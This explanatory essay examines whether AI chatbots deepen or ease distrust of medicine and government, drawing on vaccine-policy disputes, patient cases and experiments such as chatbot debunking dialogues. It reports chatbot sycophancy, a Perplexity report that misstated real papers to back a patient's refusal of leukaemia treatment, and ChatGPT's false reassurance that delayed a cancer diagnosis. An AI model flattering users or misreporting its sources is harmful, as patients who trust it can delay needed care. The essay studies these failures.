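# Whether AI chatbots deepen or ease distrust of medicine, science and government

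## What institutional distrust is, and how a chatbot could change it

Institutional distrust is the expectation that a body such as a hospital, a health agency or a government is incompetent, dishonest or hostile to one's interests. In medicine, it affects how people respond to advice. *Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026), a review of research on how health authorities talk to the public, lists distrust of institutions among the main reasons people hesitated over COVID-19 vaccines, along with worries about safety and the speed of development.

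People have recently begun taking such doubts to AI chatbots. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed questions in fluent prose on almost any subject, and about a third of US adults told KFF, an American health policy research and polling organisation, that they had used AI for health information in the past year. Some of these users already suspect their doctor of hiding something, or think the government lied to them during the pandemic. A conversation with a chatbot might strengthen or weaken that suspicion. It is hard to find out which, partly because most researchers have measured something other than distrust.

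The definition has several parts, and a person can doubt an institution on one but not another. One patient might think the local hospital means well but is too overstretched to read a scan properly. Another might think the drug regulator employs brilliant people who serve the drug companies. A list of the regulator's scientific credentials might reassure someone who doubts its competence, but not someone who suspects corruption. Distrust may also be directed at only part of an institution. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll that KFF reported in March 2026, 67% of Americans were confident that career scientists at the federal health agencies give the public trustworthy information, but only 43% were confident that the agencies' leaders do.

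Distrust is entrenched when a person held it before the conversation, strongly enough to discount what the institution says. Entrenched distrust is harder to correct than other distrust, whether a person or a machine tries.

### What distrust is not

Someone can hold a false belief about medicine without distrusting it, though people often treat such beliefs as a sign of distrust. In its autumn 2026 poll, KFF found that about half of parents wrongly think it is better for a child's health to space the shots further apart. Yet supporters of both parties had high confidence in many of the established childhood vaccines. Many of those parents presumably support vaccination and are wrong about one fact. Conversely, someone can know everything in a textbook about the measles vaccine and still expect the health agency to hide a safety problem if it found one.

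A typical study asks people how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that a particular statement is true, and asks again after the conversation. The difference, in belief points, measures how much their belief in that statement changed. If someone becomes 20 points less sure that a government agency staged an event, that person may trust the agency more, or may only be less sure of one of many accusations against it.

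Belief and trust can move in opposite directions. Petersen and colleagues, whose work Nan reviews, studied the effects of health authorities disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks as well as its benefits. This openness can temporarily make people less willing to take the vaccine, but it strengthens their trust in the authorities. A researcher who measured only willingness would miss the gain in trust and judge the honest message a failure.

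Conspiracy thinking is also separate from distrust. A conspiracy belief is the belief that powerful people secretly coordinated to cause an event or hide the truth about it. Psychologists also study a general tendency to see hidden plots behind events, which varies from person to person much like a personality trait. People can distrust an institution without believing in a plot. For example, a woman whose doctors dismissed her pain for ten years may thoroughly distrust medicine. Conspiracy believers do usually distrust the institution they accuse, so a study of either conspiracy belief or distrust gives some indirect evidence about the other.

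Ordinary caution can also make people hesitate. The World Health Organization's advisers define vaccine hesitancy as delay or refusal when vaccination is available, and Nan stresses that many hesitant people eventually vaccinate. Their reasons include cost, transport, clinic hours and a judgement that the disease poses little threat. A widely used questionnaire sorts the reasons under five headings, and only one of them, confidence, concerns trust. Another is "calculation", meaning extensive searching and weighing of information, and people who do more of it tend to be more hesitant. This is relevant to chatbots because they are tools for this kind of searching, but the correlation doesn't show whether searching makes people hesitant or hesitant people search more.

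### Why distrust resists correction

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) summarises the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They show that correcting conspiracy theories and related misinformation reliably reduces belief, but the effects are typically modest and often shrink or vanish among the most committed believers. Psychologists have offered several explanations for these limits, which suggest different remedies.

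The simplest effect of distrust is that people discount the source. If someone thinks a health agency lies, its statement that a vaccine is safe gives them little reason to change their mind. In a classic 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles, including one on whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, and varied only the source named on them. Students changed their opinions far more often when they considered the named source trustworthy. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because they remembered the argument better than who had made it. The experiment measured opinions on the topics, not trust in institutions. But it suggests a chatbot might matter because its answers often blend many sources and leave the reader unsure who made the argument.

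People also reason towards the conclusion they want. In an experiment Ziva Kunda published in 1987, students read an article linking caffeine to a breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the article, caffeine consumption made no such difference. This experiment, too, measured belief in one claim. The same process could sustain distrust, because a patient who dreads a treatment has a motive to find fault with the doctor recommending it.

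When people feel that somebody is taking a choice away from them, they may try to reassert it. Psychologists call this reactance. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm tested the idea in 2016 with two hypothetical vaccination decisions in a row. The first vaccination was compulsory for some participants. Among people with a rather negative attitude to vaccination, compulsion caused anger and reduced uptake of the second, voluntary vaccine by 39%. This leaves open whether participants came to think worse of the authority that compelled them.

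An official denial can look like evidence of a cover-up. Someone who believes that an agency is hiding deaths expects the agency to deny it, so the denial fits the theory. A missing document fits too, because a competent conspirator would have destroyed it. The closest experimental evidence concerns vague messages. According to the findings Nan reviews, vague or overly reassuring messages about vaccines fail to raise acceptance, and they may erode trust and feed conspiracy beliefs. A health agency may therefore increase distrust by issuing the soothing statement that its press office would prefer.

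There is a serious argument that psychologists have overstated how hard it is to persuade distrustful people. Many believers may never have heard a good reply to their own reasons. A doctor with ten minutes can't know every claim about every vaccine, and a leaflet covers only the questions its writer thought of. Costello and colleagues had US adults who held conspiracy beliefs talk with a chatbot. To learn why these conversations reduced belief, they removed one possible cause at a time. Belief still fell when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. Both results suggest that defensiveness isn't the main obstacle. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments. This is good evidence that information reduces belief in particular conspiracy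 theories, but it doesn't settle whether the same information restores trust in the accused institution.

### When distrust is warranted

Distrust of an institution is sometimes accurate. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, deceiving them about their condition and withholding treatment. Any man in the study who suspected the doctors of lying was right. Distrust is warranted when an institution's record or present conduct gives good reason to expect incompetence, dishonesty or hostility on the matter in question, and unwarranted otherwise. People can also trust an institution too much.

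The dispute over the US childhood vaccine schedule shows how hard the line is to draw in practice. Since 1995 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has published an annual list of which vaccines children should have and when. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), an outside expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, traditionally led the yearly revision. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member and then appointed replacements. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule that federal officials had written without the usual committee process. It kept every vaccine available but stopped recommending several for all children, including the rotavirus and influenza vaccines, which it left for parents and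 doctors to decide on together.

The officials gave public trust as one of their reasons, arguing that fewer blanket recommendations would mean more informed consent and so more confidence. They also compared the United States with other rich countries and called for better safety research. Parts of their case have outside support. A 2013 Institute of Medicine report had already recommended more study of the safety of the schedule as a whole. But the Congressional Research Service found that the officials' assessment contained almost nothing on the particular circumstances of American health care and only limited information on how much illness the diseases cause in the United States.

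The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the votes the new committee had taken. Murphy concluded that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people and breached a law requiring balanced advisory panels (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The ruling concerned procedure, and KFF pointed out that Murphy did not assess whether the new recommendations were medically sound.

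By then the governments of 29 states and the capital had said they were departing from at least part of the CDC's schedule. KFF's *The Court's Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes* (2026) notes that five of those states had Republican governors, so party loyalty explains only part of the split. Medical societies published their own schedules, and some states adopted them.

In August the president issued an executive order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), with its own list of vaccines against 11 diseases for all children. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) advised reporters that the order could not legally change the schedule, because only the CDC director can do that, after an open meeting of the advisory committee. The committee was unable to hold one, and had not met since the March ruling when appeal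 judges heard the government's case on 6 October. By then the government had dropped its challenge to the block on the schedule and was contesting only the block on the 13 members. Some of the judges doubted that Murphy had justified that part of his order.

Trust can lead people to a false belief, just as distrust can. A parent in this position cannot simply defer to the authorities, because the authorities disagree. A parent who deferred to the CDC in January would have followed a schedule that the paediatricians opposed and a court suspended in March. One who deferred to the White House in August would have read that children should, as far as feasible, receive all their immunisations at separate visits, which is close to the belief about spacing that KFF classes as mistaken.

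Many Democrats and Republicans alike lack confidence in federal health agencies. In a January KFF poll, 44% of adults, including 51% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans, had at least some confidence in the agencies to make recommendations about the childhood vaccine schedule. Only 34% of adults were confident that the agencies would act independently. These questions measured trust in the agencies themselves. KFF also found that the changes to the schedule had made parents less trusting, though the government had said they would restore trust.

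A chatbot that always raised trust in institutions would therefore be a bad one. In Tuskegee, it would have sent men back to the doctors who were deceiving them. On the vaccine schedule, it would have to promote one institution by disparaging another or concealing their disagreement. A better aim is for users to trust an institution on each question as much as its reliability on that question warrants. If asked about the schedule, a chatbot with this aim would explain who recommends what, which procedure they followed and what the evidence is for each vaccine. Some users would trust the CDC less after reading such an answer, but that would not make it a worse answer.

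This aim is harder to measure than a rise in trust, because someone has to judge how reliable the institution is. Researchers can sensibly avoid much of this difficulty by choosing plainly false claims, but their results then apply best to the easiest cases.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. Given a question, the model calculates how likely each possible fragment is to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not check whether a sentence is true. The model often produces true sentences because its training text contained many of them and because later training rewards accuracy. Many chatbots also search the web and use what they find in the answer, which helps with topics such as the vaccine schedule,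 where the position changed several times in 2026.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers also train it on human approval. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train another model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Suppose the people comparing answers mostly prefer accuracy, but slightly favour an answer that shares the opinion in the question. The scoring model learns both preferences, and the chatbot's training reinforces both. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery if an agreeable answer feels more helpful, or if the person judging it has no time to check the facts.

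The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user whatever the facts. If a user complains that a hospital lost their test results, and it did, a chatbot that agrees is correct. It would be sycophantic if it agreed just as readily with a user whose results were in the file. Developers try to train the tendency out, but the pressure towards it remains wherever approval counts as success.

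Developers can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, the instructions that a developer or researcher gives the chatbot before the user writes anything. Users don't usually see it. A hospital could instruct a model to keep to clinical guidelines and recommend an appointment, while a company selling supplements could instruct the same model to promote its products. Costello and colleagues used different system prompts to create several of their experimental conditions. They instructed the model to inform rather than persuade in one condition, to persuade without evidence in another, and to keep its replies as short as possible in a third. A study of a chatbot instructed to argue against a belief shows what the technology can do under those instructions, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when a distrustful person uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

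### What a conversation could do to distrust

The most obvious way a chatbot could deepen distrust is by agreeing with it. A user might write that their doctor prescribes a drug only because the manufacturer pays the doctor to, and ask whether that sounds right. A sycophantic reply confirms the suspicion. A subtler one calls the user's anger understandable but never addresses whether the accusation is true, and the user may well take the sympathy for confirmation. Because the chatbot appears to have no stake, its agreement may seem like an independent second opinion, even though the user's wording partly shaped it.

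A chatbot can also supply arguments the user didn't have. It may give someone who is vaguely uneasy about a vaccine a list of past drug scandals, a theory of the company's motives and replies to whatever their doctor is likely to say. Each item might be true, but the selection can still mislead, and it equips the user to dismiss the next correction. The ability that makes chatbots good at rebutting conspiracy theories also lets them rebut a doctor.

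The chatbot might simply replace the professional, even if all its answers were accurate. A patient who takes each worry to a chatbot has fewer chances to see a doctor act competently or kindly, and so fewer experiences that could contradict an existing distrust. Such a patient might hold fewer false beliefs but distrust doctors as much as before, or more, and researchers who measured only beliefs would count this as a success.

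Presenting counterevidence is the best-supported way for a chatbot to ease distrust, at least for belief. A chatbot can respond to the particular document or incident that a user finds convincing, in as much detail as the user will tolerate, and it doesn't carry the distrusted agency's name. That last advantage may shrink if the reply relies mainly on the agency's own statements, which the user can discount as before. To affect institutional distrust, the evidence probably has to concern the institution's conduct, such as how an agency detects side effects, who outside the government checks its figures, and what it did when it got something wrong.

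A chatbot can also answer without judgement. People may ask it things they would be embarrassed to ask a doctor, and they can repeat a question as often as they like. If reactance is part of the problem, a conversation without pressure ought to help. The evidence from Costello and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since presenting the conversation as a debate did not weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Patience might still affect who starts a conversation and who stays in it, because participants who had signed up for a paid study had more reason to do both than a distrustful person at home.

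Finally, a chatbot can send the user to a professional. A stock line about consulting a doctor at the end of an answer is easy to ignore. The user is more likely to follow the advice if the chatbot helps them work out what to ask, or suggests a different doctor when their complaint about the present one sounds justified. Nan reports that health-care providers remain among the most trusted sources on vaccines, and that a clear recommendation from one increases uptake. These findings are about vaccination and come from people who were already in contact with a provider, whereas someone with entrenched distrust must first be willing to make an appointment.

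## A patient who refused leukaemia treatment after consulting AI

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, liked his oncologist and kept going to his appointments, but he put off leukaemia treatment for about a year. He thought the treatment would shorten his life, and he defended that view with a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine. He died in December 2025. His son, Ben Riley, who writes a newsletter about AI, told the story in *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026). The New York Times then spoke to the family, the oncologist and one of the researchers Perplexity had cited. The Star reprinted its article as *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026).

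Neither source is neutral. Ben Riley had been warning readers about AI for a year before he learned what his father was doing, and the New York Times was suing Perplexity for copyright infringement, as its article discloses. But the oncologist's account agrees with the son's on the main points. Nobody measured Joe Riley's trust in medicine or how firmly he held his beliefs, so readers have to infer both from his messages, his doctor's notes and his family's memories.

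### From diagnosis to death

Riley earned his doctorate in 1977 and published about 50 research articles, mostly on what sustained drug use does to the brain. Around 1983 he fell ill, and he never worked again. On good days he felt as if he had flu, and on bad days as if his nervous system were on fire. Some doctors suspected encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, but others found no sign of it, and nobody ever settled the matter. According to The Star, decades of this made him sceptical of the medical system. If he doubted doctors' competence, his scepticism was fairly reasonable, because they had failed to explain his illness for forty years.

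In 2024 he learned that he had lung cancer, kidney disease and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), a cancer of the white blood cells. He accepted radiation for the lung cancer and, after some false starts, treatment for his kidneys. CLL often progresses slowly, and many patients safely go years without treatment. But Riley's symptoms were getting worse, and in August 2024 his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, told him it was time to start treatment. Marzbani recommended venetoclax, a pill that kills the cancer cells, and infusions of obinutuzumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack them. Riley wanted to think about it.

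By the next appointment, the patient was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which CLL turns into a fast-growing lymphoma. He also believed that the recommended drugs would make it worse. Marzbani found nothing in the patient's symptoms, laboratory results or CT scans to suggest the transformation. He didn't know that the patient was regularly asking several AI tools about his cancer.

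Riley was particularly fond of Perplexity, which he also used for mortgage advice and baseball fixtures. Perplexity searches the web and returns a written answer with links to its sources. A link shows where the program looked, but the linked page may not support the sentence beside it.

Riley's family knew none of this. He had told them that treatment wasn't urgent, which is true for many people with CLL. In the summer of 2025 Ben looked through his father's online medical record and found a note in which Marzbani had warned that "the window of treatment may close the longer he postpones". Then a new message appeared in the record, in which Riley had sent Marzbani his AI research to justify refusing the drugs.

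Ben emailed the Perplexity report to two specialists whose work it cited. Both replied within hours and urged Joe to listen to his oncologist. One, David Bond in Ohio, thought the studies in the report were only loosely related to the topic and the percentages looked invented, and he did not recognise the summary of his own research.

He refused treatment for several more months, until his failing health led him to try the drugs. They quickly lowered his white blood cell count, but by then he was too frail to tolerate them well, and after a few infusions he asked for a break. A week before Christmas, a police officer making a welfare check found him dead. The official causes of death included CLL.

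Perplexity told the New York Times that it was "deeply saddened by Mr Riley's loss" and remained committed to improving accuracy. In the remarks the article quotes, the company neither disputed the errors nor explained how they arose. Within three months of Ben's essay, Perplexity and three other large technology companies had released health tools that encourage users to upload their medical records.

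### Why checking the papers did not protect him

Joe Riley didn't simply take an AI's word for things. He often read the papers that the tools cited and tried to confirm that they matched the answers, though he had no medical training. People who warn about AI usually recommend this precaution, and it works well against invented references. When Ben said the report might be full of hallucinations, or fabrications by the model, Joe texted him one of the cited papers, which was real, with the comment "Here is the 'hallucination'."

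The report misstated what the papers showed. To spot this, a reader has to know which patients a study included, what it compared, and whether its result applies to the decision at hand. Bond saw the problem on a first reading because he had done some of the research. Riley had worked in a different field and had left science four decades earlier. He understood the papers well enough to find passages that seemed to fit the report's claims, which may have been worse than not understanding them at all.

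A more basic error was the assumption behind the whole argument, that he had Richter's transformation. He showed no sign of it, and the evidence on that question was in his own blood tests and scans, not in any paper. Even a flawless summary of the research on Richter's would therefore have misled him.

He also had a reason to want one side of the evidence to be right, and so to read it generously. Ben writes that his father had deep misgivings about spending time in hospitals, then corrects this to "fear". Heavy coffee drinkers in Ziva Kunda's experiment had a similar motive when they doubted an article that threatened them.

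The Star describes Joe Riley as by all accounts an ideal user, educated and careful. But Ben writes in his essay that he found old neurological reports in his father's filing cabinet, describing exceptional verbal ability alongside difficulty with fairly simple logical tasks. The reports are a reason to be careful about treating Riley as the typical well-informed patient, though it is unknown whether the difficulty still mattered in 2025.

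### Why the confrontation hardened his view

One morning in July 2025, before writing to the specialists, Ben phoned his father and asked him to sign a waiver so that Marzbani could speak to the family. Joe refused. Ben yelled at him for staking his life on the Perplexity report, then hung up. Shortly afterwards, Joe sent the text with the paper attached, in which he called the evidence "crystal clear".

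Reactance would explain much of this. Ben was asking for a say in his father Joe's medical care, but he was also attacking Joe's ability to read science, and Joe bristled at anyone who questioned his intellectual judgement. The accusation was also easy to rebut, because a general warning that AI makes things up loses its force once the other person produces one genuine paper, and Joe had a stack of them.

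By that evening Ben had much stronger evidence, from the same researchers his father was relying on. He phoned again and, drawing on his years as a lawyer, calmly explained that three doctors had independently concluded that the report was misleading. According to the essay, his father "didn't respond at all". The specific, well-sourced correction had also failed, at least for some months. The morning's quarrel may have made Joe unwilling to listen, or he may have been beyond persuading by then.

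This seems to conflict with the experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which facts reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants knew the chatbot was trying to change their minds. But those participants had much less at stake. Giving up a theory about a public event hurts a person's pride a little, whereas Riley would have had to admit that he had wasted months of a treatment window, and then go to hospital for the infusions he dreaded. The person correcting him was also his son. Their relationship had been strained for years, and talking about AI had helped to mend it.

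### What the distrust, the errors and the citations contributed

Ben Riley writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." He thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without AI his father would have latched on to other research to support his aversion to treatment. But he also believes that the AI probably hastened the decline and added to the pain. The AI Incident Database's entry for *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026) describes Perplexity as "allegedly contributing" to delayed treatment.

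There is good evidence that Riley's distrust and fear would have caused some delay anyway. He asked for time in August 2024, before he had mentioned Richter's to his oncologist. But he accepted radiation for one cancer and treatment for his kidneys in roughly the same period, so a general aversion to medicine can't fully explain why he refused the leukaemia drugs.

The false claim that these particular drugs would harm him is the strongest reason to think that the AI made a difference, because it gave a reluctant patient a medical objection. Ben states flatly in his essay that his father believed the claim because Perplexity told him so. The published evidence is weaker. Nobody has published Riley's questions or established when he first asked about Richter's, and the report that Ben saw reached the oncologist in the summer of 2025, apparently months after Riley had announced his belief.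 He may have learned of Richter's from an AI tool. Or he may have come across it somewhere else, asked whether the drugs could make it worse, and received an answer shaped to fit the question. Experiments on how readily chatbots agree with their users make the second possibility plausible, but they cannot show what happened here.

The citations probably mattered most for how long the belief lasted. A man with 50 publications is unlikely to have sent his oncologist a post from a patients' forum, but a document with percentages and references to specialists gave him something he could defend to his doctor and his son in the language of his old profession. He seems to have thought he was following the science more closely than Marzbani was, so urging him to trust science would have achieved nothing.

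On balance, Riley would probably have hesitated even without AI, but the report made his hesitation longer and harder to argue with. It is impossible to work out how much longer he hesitated because of it.

It is also doubtful that the AI deepened Riley's distrust of institutions rather than giving him a reason to act on it. He went on seeing Marzbani and sent him the research, and after Riley died, Marzbani wrote that he would miss the banter. Any visible change in Riley's trust seems to have been in the chatbots, since towards the end he was sending his son articles and videos about the limitations of AI.

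This case shows that a scientifically trained person who checks sources can still base a dangerous decision on a misreported paper, and that an attentive oncologist may not know where the patient's certainty came from. It doesn't show how often this happens. Estimating that requires surveys of how many users skip care after asking a chatbot, and even those can't easily show what the same people would have done otherwise. Newspapers also have little reason to report on a frightened patient whom a chatbot persuaded to accept treatment, so a collection of published cases will make chatbots look worse than they are.

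### What refusing treatment can cost

The best-known estimate comes from *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (2018), by Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale. The study used a large American cancer registry to compare 281 people who chose alternative medicine, and had no surgery, radiotherapy, chemotherapy or hormone treatment, with 560 similar patients who had conventional treatment. All had breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs. After five years, about 55% of the alternative medicine group were alive, against 78% of the conventional treatment group. Overall, the people who relied on alternative medicine were two and a half times as likely to die during the study period.

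The difference varied by cancer. The risk of death was more than five times as high for breast cancer and about twice as high for lung cancer. For prostate cancer, which often grows slowly, there was no clear difference in the years studied. Patients had chosen their own treatment, so the groups may have differed in ways the registry didn't record. Some who refused at first may also have accepted conventional treatment later, which would make refusal look safer than it is. The study recorded treatment and survival, but not whether patients distrusted their doctors.

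None of them had leukaemia, so the figures can't be applied directly to Riley, who in any case eventually accepted treatment. A trial of the drugs he refused gives a better idea of their benefit. In 2019, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues reported on 432 patients with untreated CLL who, like Riley, had other illnesses. After two years, 88% of those who received venetoclax and obinutuzumab were alive without disease progression, compared with 64% of those who received obinutuzumab with an older chemotherapy drug. Death rates were similar in the two groups at that point. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't measure the effect of a year's delay, but it shows that Riley was refusing an effective treatment.

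### A patient who trusted the chatbot's reassurance

Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old psychologist by training from Killarney in Ireland, also lost time after consulting a chatbot, though for different reasons. Early in 2025 he began asking ChatGPT about a persistent sore throat. His father had had cancer, and he wondered whether he might have it too. *ChatGPT Told a Man His Symptoms Were Fine*, by Al-Sibai, draws on screenshots Tierney gave the Daily Mail, in which ChatGPT called cancer "highly unlikely". When he reported that he could swallow a biscuit again, it called this "a very encouraging sign". It also joked that if the cause turned out to be cancer, it would write his court affidavit and buy him a Guinness. A few months later doctors diagnosed him with stage-four cancer of the oesophagus.

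Tierney has said that ChatGPT "probably delayed" his getting serious attention and may have shortened his life by a few months. He also acknowledges that its answer was statistically right, since very few 37-year-olds with a sore throat have cancer. But when his symptoms were at their worst, he couldn't swallow even fluids, and under British guidelines doctors should offer an urgent endoscopy to anyone who has difficulty swallowing. A good answer would have been that cancer was unlikely but that he should see a doctor that week. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional advice and is not intended for treating any health condition.

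The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident on the ground that the delay indirectly harmed Tierney's health. The entry is a machine-written summary, so it isn't independent confirmation. MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors* adds that a hospital had sent him home with reflux tablets before he turned to ChatGPT. If so, the chatbot repeated a reassurance that doctors had given first. But the other accounts don't mention this, and MedBound Times also says he lives in the UK.

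Riley rejected his doctor's repeated recommendation, whereas Tierney had received none, and no one has reported that he particularly distrusted doctors. He attributed his delay to a "systemic male belief" that he didn't need a doctor. A chatbot better at rebutting suspicions about medicine would not have helped him, but a firm instruction to see a doctor might have been enough. That instruction would have had less effect on Riley, who was already seeing one.

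Later complaints mostly resemble Tierney's. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reported a family's lawsuit over the death of a woman with epilepsy. Two weeks earlier, the same outlet's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* (2026) reported a daughter's claim that ChatGPT misread her mother's cancer records and discouraged the family from urgent conversations. Both families allege that ChatGPT gave false comfort.

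### How often chatbots answer cancer questions badly

In February 2025, researchers led by Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute, a biomedical research centre in the Los Angeles area, put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They reported the results in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller, Marcon, Zenone and colleagues, 2026). Ten questions concerned cancer, and the rest covered vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts on each topic rated the answers. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The researchers assessed only the answers, not users' beliefs or trust.

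Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic and 19.6% highly so. The Independent's *AI chatbots increasingly suggest alternatives to chemotherapy leaving experts worried* (2026) mistakenly applied the 49.6% figure to cancer alone. The chatbots did best on cancer and vaccines, and Landymore, in *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*, reports that around 75% of answers on each topic were unproblematic. Roughly a quarter of the cancer answers, or about a dozen of the 50, could therefore mislead a patient.

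The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards error. Some only raise a popular worry, such as whether sugar or 5G causes cancer. Another asks which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, which assumes that some are. The chatbots warned that such therapies lack scientific support, but then listed acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets". Some also named clinics, according to *AI chatbots are giving people alternatives to chemotherapy, study finds*, an NBC News report copied by NBC News Clone. Open-ended questions accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, according to figures in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026).

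Tiller defends the wording by saying that people who already believe something ask about it this way. The researchers also concede that the wording may have overstated how common bad answers are. Both points seem right. The figures are probably too high for the average user, but someone who suspects that oncologists are hiding a better cure is more likely than most to ask a question that assumes it.

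The findings on references are the most relevant to Riley. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list, and the median reference was only 40% complete, yet the answers consistently sounded confident. However, Perplexity wasn't among the chatbots tested, and the models were old. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists no version newer than December 2024, and the ChatGPT model dated from 2022.

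Tests of later models are more encouraging about the accuracy of answers. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of answers about a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers. None of the 8 came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and none of the 44 was potentially harmful. References have improved less. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of the references ChatGPT-5.2 supplied about rosacea, a common skin condition, were fabricated. A patient who looked those up would at least discover that they didn't exist, whereas Riley found a real paper when he checked and took that as proof that the report was sound.

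## Chatbots instructed to argue against conspiracy beliefs

Joe Riley's case can't show how much a chatbot changed his mind, because nobody knows what he would have believed without one. Experiments can measure a chatbot's effect by randomly assigning people to discuss either a suspicion or something harmless with it, then comparing the two groups. The best-known of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of a conspiracy belief, and it often could, at least partly. Almost all the results concern belief in one particular claim. A few of the researchers also asked about trust, but they have published much less about the answers.

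### The 2024 experiments

People who believe the same conspiracy theory often have different reasons. One person may doubt the moon landings because of how the flag moved, and another because no country has sent anyone back since. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address each believer's own evidence, and that a chatbot could.

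The researchers recruited American adults through an online survey company. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained what had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, condensed each participant's answers into a single sentence. Participants rated their confidence that their sentence was true from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers excluded anyone who answered below 50 from the analysis because they didn't count as believers.

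The chatbot then received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The chatbot often wrote hundreds of words per reply, addressing whatever the participant had just raised. Afterwards, the participant rated the same sentence again. A conversation in which a chatbot is instructed to argue against the user's conspiracy belief is a debunking dialogue. A control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

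In all, 2,190 conspiracy believers took part. In the first experiment, the debunking group's belief fell by about 21%, from roughly 84 points to 66, while the control group's fell by 1%. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points, an effect size (d) of 1.15 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79).

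The 20% reduction that news reports usually cite is the fall in average belief, not the share of people who changed their minds. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

Some of the theories were about medicine. One participant thought that drug companies and the government were hiding cures for cancer and AIDS because the cures would ruin the industry. The dialogue reduced belief by 11.8 points among people whose theory was about COVID-19, which was close to the average.

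The researchers questioned the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that their belief had risen again. About a third had dropped out by the second follow-up. But in the debunking group, those who stayed had started with about as much belief as those who left, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the chatbot made in conversations on 11 common topics. The checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading, and found no political bias. This was a small sample from more than a thousand conversations, and most of the topics were old theories already investigated at length. The model couldn't search the web, so it relied on what it had learned in training.

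A chatbot that argues this well might also talk people out of justified suspicions. About 1% of participants in the second experiment named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, which differed significantly from the fall among everyone else. It is encouraging that the chatbot didn't persuade them despite its instructions, but so few people named a true conspiracy that the actual effect could be a large rise or a large fall.

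The conversations also affected some beliefs that participants had not discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated their belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories they had not discussed fell by 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

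In the second experiment, people who had a debunking dialogue said they were more inclined to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory, and to ignore or argue with its believers. Their stated willingness to join a protest supporting the theory didn't change significantly, but few had wanted to protest beforehand. The researchers also tried to observe an action, by inviting participants to sign a petition against their theory, but had to discard the results because GPT-4 Turbo had written so many of the petitions badly. For example, a petition meant to oppose the belief that the government was hiding aliens instead demanded more openness about aliens.

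### Which part of the conversation did the work

The 2024 results had several possible explanations. People might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, responded well to a patient listener, or given in because the replies were so long. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used the newer GPT-5.2. Both again measured how strongly participants believed their own conspiracy theories.

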